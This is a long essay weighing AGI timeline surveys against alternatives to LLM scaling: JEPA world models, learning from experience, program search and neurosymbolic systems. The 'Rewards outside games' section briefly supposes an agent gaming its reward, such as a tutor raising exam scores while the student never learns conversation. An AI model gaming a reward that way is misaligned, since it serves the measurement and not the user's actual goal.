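Suppose she gives scaling a 20% chance of being enough, and in that case an 80% chance of producing AGI by 2035. If scaling isn't enough, she gives a 45% chance that researchers will find new methods and build AGI with them by 2035. Her overall probability is

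0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

Her median date is therefore around 2035, close to the Metaculus forecast, and she still belongs to AAAI's 76%. If she lowers the chance of new methods from 45% to 10%, the total falls to 24%, even though her view of scaling hasn't changed. A scaling sceptic's date depends mostly on how fast she expects people to develop new methods, which AAAI's question does not measure.

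The 2022 survey of NLP researchers shows a milder version of the same combination. Most respondents rejected scaling as a general solution, but a narrow majority saw recent large-scale models as progress towards AGI. A respondent could consistently hold both views, believing that language models are part of the route and that something else is also needed.

Past shifts in AI research give some support to people who expect a change of method. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, count three research paradigms before deep learning: symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning. They date the field's start to 1956 and the latest shift to about fifteen years before their report, around 2010. The three paradigms therefore lasted an average of roughly 18 years each, and at that rate the next shift would come around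 2028.

That average is a weak basis for a forecast because it rests on three cases and a loose definition of "paradigm". It also doesn't give a date for AGI, since the next paradigm could arrive on time and still fall well short. Jensen and colleagues point out that people hailed each earlier paradigm as a new age of AI and saw its limits only later. They propose six possible successors, including neuro-symbolic AI and embodied AI, but chose them because they are possible, not necessarily likely.

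### How much the surveys are worth

A survey of experts is useful evidence when the experts know something that outsiders don't and have a record of judging it well. AI researchers know more than most people about how models work and where they fail, but it is less clear whether that helps them predict AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided a field is. They prefer surveys that ask researchers to reflect on their own field, and give AAAI's as an example. But AAAI's question about whether scaling will produce AGI is also about the future, and it doesn't specify a date by which anyone could check the answer.

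Selection affects all of these surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take their survey in mid-2024, and 7.6% responded, a rate they say is in line with similar work. AAAI surveyed its own community, and researchers have worked on symbolic reasoning since the earliest days of the field. A survey of people who train large models might give a very different answer about scaling, though they would have their own reasons to be optimistic.

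The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts more than most news about AI does. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. That is two or three times the five-year shift in AI Impacts' date between its last two surveys. A change between surveys therefore means little unless both asked the same question.

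Optimists have a financial reason to exaggerate. Fortune observes that predictions of early AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on computing hardware and energy. Altman and Amodei make such predictions while running companies that depend on this investment.

Academic sceptics have interests too. AAAI's report says that researchers are moving to companies because companies have the necessary hardware, and that universities don't develop the leading models. Most academics can contribute little to AGI unless it needs new ideas, in which case their work matters a great deal. Jensen and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, argue for research programmes that explore alternatives and credit federal funding with supporting earlier shifts. They may well be right, but the programmes they argue for could also fund their own work.

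Researchers may also be cautious out of habit. AAAI's report describes how the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and how its members learned to avoid speculating about the future. The report, which others cite for its scepticism, also acknowledges that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with instructions in plain English.

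Shorter-term forecasts suggest that experts have recently been too cautious. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, FRI's panel forecast a score of 14%, and models reached 33%. The test's problems change over time, so the forecast and the result may not cover exactly the same set. FRI concludes more broadly in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to discount the panel's later dates somewhat, but a weaker reason to dismiss AAAI's respondents, because a sceptic can expect rapid progress on programming tests and still deny that it leads to AGI.

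The more likely researchers would be to give this answer even if scaling were enough, the less the 76% should change anyone's mind. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that scaling falls short should raise it to 67% if a sceptical majority is twice as likely in that case as when scaling is enough. If researchers would be nearly as sceptical either way, with a ratio of 1.25, the probability should rise only to 56%. The field's long-standing scepticism, its members' interests and their recent underestimates are all reasons to prefer the smaller update. The 475 responses also aren't independent, because the respondents read many of the same papers and learn from the same people.

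The reasons for the scepticism are more informative than the percentage because researchers can test them. According to The Decoder, AAAI's report lists the familiar gaps in continual learning, memory and causal reasoning, along with long-term planning and interaction with the physical world. The chapter on embodied AI, for example, argues that a system can't learn how to act just by reading text or watching video, because it has to intervene in the world and see what happens. But the chapter identifies no intrinsic obstacle so far to embodied systems with human-level performance, and concludes that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

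## A different path: learning a model of the world by observation

Yann LeCun's research programme also starts from the complaint that text cannot teach a system how the physical world responds to actions. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and a 10-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt. He argues that people can do this because they already know a great deal about how the world works, most of it nonverbal. Self-driving cars, which don't run on LLMs, need vastly more practice. Waymo's have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

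LeCun also compared the amounts of data. By his estimate, the optic nerves have two million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, and a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years:

2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

An LLM of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. That text would take a person 170,000 years to read, but the child had seen over 50 times more data.

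That ratio no longer holds in LeCun's 2026 speech in India, where his figures for a child's four years of vision and the internet's public text are about equal, partly because he had cut his estimate for the child to roughly a tenth of what it was. Bytes are a poor measure anyway, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent with far less input. His argument about the kind of data is stronger, because text rarely records what people find too obvious to write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

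### Do errors add up?

LeCun's other argument is that LLMs are "doomed" because they produce one token after another. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per step, e | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
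| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The formula doesn't set a maximum length. A system has a 50% chance of finishing about 0.69/e steps, so halving the error rate doubles that number. In posts reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but says it can't eliminate the problem. He is right, but people make mistakes too, and AGI doesn't require an error rate of zero.

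The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that no later step can repair them. A version of the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* states the first assumption. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and examines whether real systems meet both assumptions. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, notes that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one.

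The result changes a lot if the system can correct its mistakes. Suppose it goes wrong on 1% of steps, and has a 10% chance of getting back on track at each step after that. The chance that it is on track levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, instead of falling toward zero as the task gets longer. If 2% of its mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, its chance of avoiding a permanent mistake does decay exponentially, but much more slowly than without correction. Over 1,000 steps, that chance is still about 82%.

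METR's data don't fit the simple formula well. If agents failed at a constant rate per unit of work, a system that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete only 0.1% of ten-hour tasks, since ½¹⁰ is about 0.001. METR's fitted curve implies about 12%. Agents correcting their own mistakes could explain the difference, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also flatten the curve. Still, the time horizons of token-by-token systems have risen from seconds to hours, so these systems aren't limited by an error rate that developers can't reduce. LeCun's 2024 slides also listed mathematics, planning and tool use among the things LLMs are not good for, an assessment that looks much less accurate now.

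### How a joint embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's proposal comes from a difficulty with predicting video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but there are too many possible next frames to list. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network that must predict a single frame minimizes its average squared pixel error by drawing a faint ball in both places. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, says it avoids generative models, which predict the data itself, because sensor data is unpredictable. In *The Annotated JEPA*, Litman (2026) explains that this is less of a problem for text because language is already a compressed summary of what people know.

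A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the missing data instead. For video, training works as follows:

1. The training program hides patches of a clip, leaving a partial clip, x. The complete clip is y.
2. An encoder, E, converts x into lists of numbers called a representation.
3. A second encoder, Ē, converts y into a representation in the same way.
4. A predictor, P, takes E(x) and the positions of the hidden patches, Δ, and predicts the representation of those patches.
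5. The program adjusts E and P to reduce the difference between the prediction and the second encoder's output, |P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)|, on the hidden patches.

Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor, so the representation can omit unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, while keeping the path of a moving object.

The trouble is that this loss has a useless minimum. If both encoders produce the same constant output for every clip, the prediction is always perfect and the representation contains no information. Researchers call this collapse, and *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes two standard ways to prevent it. In one, the second encoder's parameters are a slowly moving average of the first's:

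θ̄ ← m·θ̄ + (1 − m)·θ

Here m is close to 1, and the program never adjusts the second encoder directly to make the prediction easier. LeCun acknowledges in his slides that researchers don't fully understand why methods of this kind work. The alternative adds a penalty to the loss when the numbers in the representation barely vary between examples or duplicate one another. A constant output has no variation, so it incurs the penalty.

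A model trained this way can fill in gaps in video, but it can't predict the effects of its own actions. For planning, developers train another predictor that takes the current representation and an action, and predicts the next representation. The system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, then samples many sequences of actions. For each sequence, the predictor estimates the final state, and the system measures the distance between that state and the goal. The system then samples again near the best sequences and repeats this several times. It carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again. LeCun prefers this kind of planning to reinforcement learning, which he would keep mainly for correcting the model when a plan fails.

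### V-JEPA 2

LeCun's team at Meta ran the fullest test of the idea on real robots before 2026. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on 22 million samples, mostly online videos totaling over a million hours. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter action predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, which included failures and had no rewards or task labels.

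The team tested the system, without further training, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared the results with those of Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot actions. The table gives average success over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
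| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but twenty trials per task is very few. With 16 successes out of 20, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Oddly, the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping it, though the longer task came with extra goal pictures.

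People did the higher-level planning for pick-and-place by supplying one image of the object in the gripper, another of it near its destination and a third of the finished job. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. They report that the model's predictions become less accurate the further ahead it predicts, because each prediction builds on the last.

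This is the same kind of error accumulation that LeCun criticizes in LLMs. The robot corrects for it by checking the result of each action and planning again. An LLM agent does something similar when it runs its code, reads the error message and tries again, so feedback from the environment may matter more for controlling these errors than the choice between tokens and abstract representations.

V-JEPA 2 isn't obviously closer to a child's efficiency either. It was trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times the waking hours LeCun calculates for a four-year-old, who can already pick up a box.

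### AMI Labs and the results of 2026

LeCun's company has had little time to produce results. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the investment. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in the same article that it would start with fundamental research and couldn't release a product in three months. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that in March 2026 the company had no product or research result.

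In October it published a system for the kind of planning that V-JEPA 2 had left to people. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. A person decides to go to the airport, then to find a taxi, then to walk down to the street, without planning each muscle movement. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below and gives it subgoals. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, and planning with three levels used less compute. The upper levels kept track of the robot's location but not the position of its legs.

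Adding levels didn't always help. A fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%. Three levels did poorly at pushing a block into place, probably because the recordings were too short to give the upper levels enough training data. In tasks that involved handling objects, the upper levels discarded little detail. The hierarchy also helped when the team tested plans against recordings from real robots, but that is much easier than controlling a robot as it moves.

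Randall Balestriero, who supervised that work with LeCun, reported further gains the same month in *LeWAM* (2026), which trained one model both to propose actions and to predict their results. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9%. These are large improvements in a short time, though the system still failed at more than half of the long tasks.

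This work is far from AGI, especially if AGI means doing cognitive work. Advocates hope the same approach will eventually handle abstract goals. Transformer gives the example of an office worker who breaks "launch in a new market" into smaller steps. Researchers have begun to apply the approach outside robotics, and French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) describes an attempt to model financial markets with a JEPA. But success in mazes is weak evidence that the approach can plan for a business.

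### World models that generate what they predict

Other developers build "world models", but many of these produce images or video, which LeCun thinks is the wrong target. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world", while continuing to develop its LLMs. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates up to a minute of video from images and can reconstruct a scene in three dimensions. The company says Atlas improves with more training compute and expects this to continue.

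Assran and colleagues compared the two approaches by planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times more options. In one laboratory, V-JEPA 2 placed the cup successfully in eight of ten trials and Cosmos in none, but each grasped a box only twice. This supports LeCun's claim that generating every detail wastes effort, at least in planning. However, V-JEPA 2's developers ran the comparison, and it was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

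Many generative video models also avoid the faint ball, because they generate one plausible future at a time and can be run again for another. LeCun's design includes an extra variable so that the predictor can represent several possible outcomes, but V-JEPA 2's robot model predicts only one. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that a version of JEPA that represents several futures has so far worked only in theory and toy experiments, which is a big gap for a system meant to plan under uncertainty.

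The two camps may be converging. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a model from Abu Dhabi that predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, and then turns its prediction into video so people can check it against what really happens.

### World models inside language models

If LLMs already learn how the world works from text, the case for a separate world model is weaker. The best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model comes from a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but they could work out the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, it predicted moves that were legal in that position,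 so it was using its representation of the board. The following year, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, an ordinary language model.

Google DeepMind's Adam Brown argued in a debate with LeCun that a simple objective can produce complex mechanisms, as evolution did. The Decoder reports that he cited models solving Math Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and studies that found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed. LeCun replied that LLMs have superhuman knowledge in text form but lack a basic understanding of physical reality.

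An internal model can also be wrong but good enough for its training task. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in New York. It nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours.

The claim that LLMs have no world model is therefore too strong. But we don't yet know whether text gives them one accurate enough to predict the effects of unfamiliar actions, particularly physical ones. Othello has only 64 squares and its games can be recorded completely in writing, unlike activity in a kitchen. A fair test would give an LLM-based system and a JEPA the same new physical task and the same amount of practice.

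### How much the new path depends on scale

LeCun's programme still needs compute. Assran and colleagues raised their encoder's average score on six recognition tests by four points, to 88.2%, using more video, a larger network, longer training and higher resolution. Planning also takes compute. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a paper on reducing this compute, H-JEPA starts with 25 to 800 candidate action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds.

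The strongest evidence comes from Meta. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained robot world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters and found that their prediction error, L, followed a formula in training compute, C:

L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E

E is the error that no amount of compute removes, as in the Chinchilla formula, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The formula predicted the error of models larger than those used to fit it, and models with lower error planned more successfully. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² FLOP could solve object-handling tasks that couldn't be done by moving straight towards the goal. On a real robot arm, models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping something, while smaller ones often dropped it.

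If these results hold up, forecasters could extrapolate from JEPAs much as they do from LLMs. The 10²² FLOP threshold is at most about 1/800 of the compute estimated for GPT-4, so developers could already do far larger runs. But the trend appeared only after researchers had found a suitable encoder. Zholus and colleagues got predictable scaling with V-JEPA 2.1 but not with V-JEPA 2, and forecasters could not have predicted from compute trends when the better encoder would arrive.

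Robot data will probably be harder to get than compute. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot and got 6,692 hours of recorded actions, less than half the time a child is awake in four years. Video without actions is plentiful, and V-JEPA 2 showed that it can replace some of the robot data. Whether this path can scale as quickly as language models did will depend largely on how much robot data such video can replace.

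## A different path: learning from experience, searching for programs, and using symbols

LeCun's systems learn mostly by watching. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Rich Sutton (2025) argue that AI should learn mainly by acting and seeing what happens. Silver led the work on the game-playing system AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, and Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson".

They argue that human data limits today's models in two ways. Developers have used up most of the text that could improve a strong system, and text contains only what people already know. They point out that an AI trained on human reasoning a thousand years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and would have needed experiments to get further. Human raters impose a similar limit, because a system can't learn a better strategy from raters who don't recognise it as better.

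Sutton's own objection to LLMs is more fundamental. In *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that an LLM learns what a person would say in a situation, while an intelligent system has to learn what will happen if it acts. Patel answered that LLMs are trained to predict what comes next and to adjust when they are wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response, and that a model in use doesn't change when something unexpected happens.

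The first half of that reply is too strong, since text contains many reports of what happened after someone acted. The second half is the familiar point about continual learning, which is accurate for any model whose parameters stay fixed after training.

### Action, reward and prediction

In Sutton's alternative, an agent spends its whole life observing its situation, acting, receiving rewards and observing the results. It learns a policy, which chooses actions, and a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. It also learns a way of representing its situation and a model of how its actions change the world.

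The value function lets the agent learn before it knows the final outcome. One common rule for updating it is

V(s) ← V(s) + a·[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the predicted reward from the earlier situation, V(s′) is the prediction from the next one, r is any reward received in between, and a sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a knight, and then estimates 70%. The game isn't over, so r is zero. If a is 0.1, the value of the earlier position rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52, and the program becomes more likely to make that capture again.

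AlphaZero is the model case for this path. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search used its output to find better moves. The program played against itself, then trained the network to suggest the moves the search had selected and to predict the winner more accurately. A better network improved the search, which produced better games to learn from. After about four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. It played 44 million games over the full nine hours.

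With more compute, AlphaZero could generate more experience, so it did not run short of data. But chess can be simulated perfectly, and its rules determine the result of each game. Silver and Sutton concede that systems of this kind never progressed from closed problems to open-ended ones, where the reward is hard to define.

### Rewards outside games

Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurable events, such as exam results, profits, energy use or a person's report of whether a cake tasted good. Someone who wants to get fitter could tell an agent so, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent would pursue those measurements in the short run, and the network would learn from the user's feedback which measurements should count.

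An agent can improve a measurement without doing what the user wanted. A Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results might teach exam technique, and the student might be satisfied until she had to hold a conversation in Spanish. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their scheme doesn't guarantee success, but say that people also set goals for one another and revise those goals when someone exploits them.

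Delay is a problem even when the reward is right. If a health agent's reward depends on a patient's condition six months later, the agent can learn from a million patients at once, but in ten years it can complete only 20 rounds of trying something, seeing the outcome and trying an improvement. A value function helps by predicting the outcome from early signs, but the agent first has to learn which signs matter. Silver and Sutton give drug trials as an example and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. For forecasters, this means that ten times more compute might produce far less than ten times more useful experience.

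### Can an LLM be the starting point?

Laboratories now train LLMs with RL, which weakens the claim that these models only imitate. Silver and Sutton count this work as an early sign of the change they want. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. They also think today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for that change.

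Sutton was much less accommodating five months later. When Patel asked why developers couldn't start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience, Sutton said that researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, though he admitted he was speculating about the psychology. He added that more scalable methods have always overtaken them. He treated success at mathematics as a separate case because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of physical actions.

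Patel's side of this argument is stronger, at least for tasks expressed in language. RL needs occasional successes to reinforce. If a task has one correct answer of 20 tokens, a network that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 succeeds about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. A pretrained model that succeeds 1% of the time gives RL successes to reinforce almost immediately. AlphaProof, the strongest example in Silver and Sutton's paper, also began with human proofs.

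Sutton also rejected the comparison with children, who seem to learn a lot by copying adults. He sees infants trying things out instead, and thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied that no squirrel has gone to the moon, and that people learn many of their most useful skills by imitating others. Both could be right about different abilities, because a system might need to learn as it acts, like a squirrel, and also draw on other people's discoveries, like a schoolchild.

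A more serious difficulty for Sutton's programme is generalisation, meaning how well what a system learns in one situation carries over to others. Sutton told Patel that the field has no good automatic methods for improving it, and that training a network on something new can disrupt what it had already learned. He meant this as a criticism of deep learning, but an agent that learns continually from experience would need such methods even more than an LLM does.

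Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company's first funding round was reportedly about $1 billion, according to a blog post, *Era of Experience* (2026).

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks the field measures the wrong thing. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. AlphaZero's 44 million games would take a person playing ten games a day about 240 fifty-year careers. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Stripped of its weights and technical terms, his formula is

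intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)]

A system therefore scores well if it masters tasks very different from its training while starting with little knowledge and seeing few examples. Nobody can calculate this score directly, because Chollet defines the quantities in it by the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and no general method can find that length. As a practical substitute, he designed ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid.

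### How a program search solves a grid puzzle

Chollet's preferred method, program synthesis, searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. In this made-up puzzle, 0 is an empty cell, 1 is blue and 2 is red, and slashes separate the rows:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 100 / 000 / 000 | 002 / 000 / 000 |
| Second example | 100 / 110 / 000 | 002 / 022 / 000 |
| Test | 010 / 100 / 100 | ? |

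Suppose the search can use instructions such as "mirror left to right", "rotate a quarter-turn clockwise" and "turn blue cells red". No single instruction turns the first input into the first output. The two-step programs "mirror, then turn red" and "rotate, then turn red" both work, because each moves the top-left cell to the top right. The second example rules out the rotation, which would give 022 / 020 / 000. Applying the remaining program to the test grid gives 020 / 002 / 002.

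The search learned this rule from two examples, without training on similar puzzles, and can apply it exactly to a grid of any size. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 100 instructions to choose from, there are 100ᵏ programs of k steps. At a million programs a second, checking every four-step program takes under two minutes, and checking every ten-step program takes about three million years.

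A neural network can help by using the examples to suggest which instructions to try. The last two columns assume that the search tries only the network's three best suggestions at each step, and that these include the right instruction 90% of the time.

| Steps in the program | Programs to check without guidance | Programs to check with guidance | Chance that the guided search includes the right program |
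|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 9 | 81% |
| 4 | 100 million | 81 | 66% |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 59,049 | 35% |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 3.5 billion | 12% |

With guidance, the search has to check far fewer programs, but the number still grows exponentially. The last column applies LeCun's error formula to a method that is supposed to avoid the weaknesses of LLMs. If the search finds no solution, it can recover by widening its choices, but it then has to check more programs.

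Another remedy is to make the programs shorter. DreamCoder, a system built by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, looked for patterns that recurred in its solutions and added them to its language as new instructions. If two such instructions replace a ten-step program, the unguided search needs to check only about 10,000 combinations. Learning useful abstractions might therefore matter more than searching faster.

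Chollet left Google in late 2024 and founded Ndea with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to combine program synthesis with deep learning. He thinks an AGI needs both because neural networks are good at perception and intuition, while discrete programs are better for exact reasoning.

### What program search has achieved

The winner of a 2020 ARC contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations, without a neural network. Four years later, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did much better on a public set by having GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. His system searched for programs, as Chollet recommended, but a language model guided the search, and the puzzles were meant to expose the limits of such models.

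The most useful results also rely on LLMs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses LLMs to modify a program, runs the new versions, and builds on those that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. But programs for matrix multiplication can be tested exactly, as can programs for Chollet's puzzles, at least on the examples. No one knows of a short program that recognises an angry customer, and a search can't test candidates against examples that nobody can score.

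Supporters can reply that neural networks should handle recognition and programs should handle reasoning. That's reasonable, but it makes Chollet's proposal harder to distinguish from current practice. When OpenAI's o3 did unexpectedly well on his puzzles in December 2024, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough and guessed that the model was searching for chains of thought that served as programs written in natural language. If he was right, RL on an LLM had produced a form of program search without anyone giving the model a special language for programs.

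### Marcus's case for variables

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit variables and rules. In one example, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which always end in 0. When he gave the network 1111, it returned 1110. A person would probably infer the rule "output whatever the input is" and answer 1111.

The network failed because training adjusts each connection in proportion to the input it carries multiplied by an error signal. The last digit was always 0 in training, so every adjustment to its connections was also 0, and the network never learned to use that digit. A symbolic program avoids this because a variable can hold any value, including one that never appeared in the examples.

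Modern architectures handle some cases like this. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text, so if it learns to copy in one place, it can also copy in another. But sharing parameters doesn't ensure that a network learns the general rule. LLMs have often multiplied short numbers well and longer ones badly, although the procedure is the same.

### A proof that uses both

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, divides the work between a language model and a symbolic program. The symbolic program starts from the facts of a geometry problem and applies rules of deduction until it reaches the goal or runs out of new conclusions. If it runs out, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the deduction starts again.

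Take a triangle ABC in which AB and AC have the same length, and suppose the system has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. In a simple illustration that its developers used, the language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The symbolic part can then complete the proof:

1. BD equals CD, because D is the midpoint.
2. AB equals AC, and the two smaller triangles share the side AD.
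3. All three sides of triangle ABD therefore match those of triangle ACD, so the angles at B and C are equal.

On 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the deduction program solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. The developers trained the language model without human proofs, using 100 million synthetic examples made by running the deduction program on random diagrams. The symbolic part therefore supplied the training data as well as checking the answers.

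AlphaProof extends this arrangement beyond geometry. Its network proposes steps in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. A completed proof earns a reward, so the system can learn by RL from its own attempts. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. However, people had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

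Nobody has a short list of reliable rules for managing a hospital, as we do for geometry. Advocates of hybrid systems can answer that rules can help a system even if they don't cover everything, just as a spreadsheet helps a manager who also has to use judgement.

### Are today's LLMs already hybrids?

An LLM that writes and runs Python or sends a proof to Lean is already partly symbolic. Marcus accepts this, and in 2025 he argued that models' gains from using code interpreters vindicated his view. He deserves some credit, because the interpreter supplies the exact handling of variables that he said networks lacked.

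But the LLM still has to turn the problem into code. If it misreads a contract and applies the interest rate to the wrong amount, the answer will be wrong even though Python does the arithmetic correctly. A deeper hybrid would represent the contract in explicit structures and check whether the model's claims about it were consistent. Nearly every leading AI agent is neurosymbolic under the broad definition, so the need for symbols is now little reason to expect a change of path.

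The case for built-in symbols also weakened in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at that year's Olympiad with LLMs that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. The models may still represent variables and rules internally, but nobody had to design those representations. Formal checkers remain valuable because they make proofs trustworthy, even if models can reason without them.

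### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever agrees that current methods lack something, but he hasn't said what should replace them. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Pretraining gave companies a low-risk way to turn money into better models. Now that the data is running out and the computers are already huge, he expects progress to depend on new ideas again. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything.

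At fourfold growth a year, developers would reach that hundredfold increase in early 2029. That gives a date for testing Sutskever's prediction, though he didn't define what would count as a transformation.

Sutskever's main reason is that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. The second will probably have the better career, and models resemble the first. He suspects that developers make this worse by designing RL tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. This would help explain why a model with excellent scores can fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

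Sutskever acknowledges that evolution might account for some of the human advantage. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a child may start with a lot of useful built-in structure. He thinks this explanation fails for mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, and concludes that people have a better way of learning. That's plausible, although people could be reusing older abilities for planning and language. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, in which case a shortage of compute would explain part of the gap.

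Sutskever expects value functions to improve RL, since a model could use them to detect a failing approach long before anyone grades its answer. But he says they would only make RL more efficient, and that anything they make possible could be achieved more slowly without them. He has ideas about the deeper problem of generalisation but declined to discuss them.

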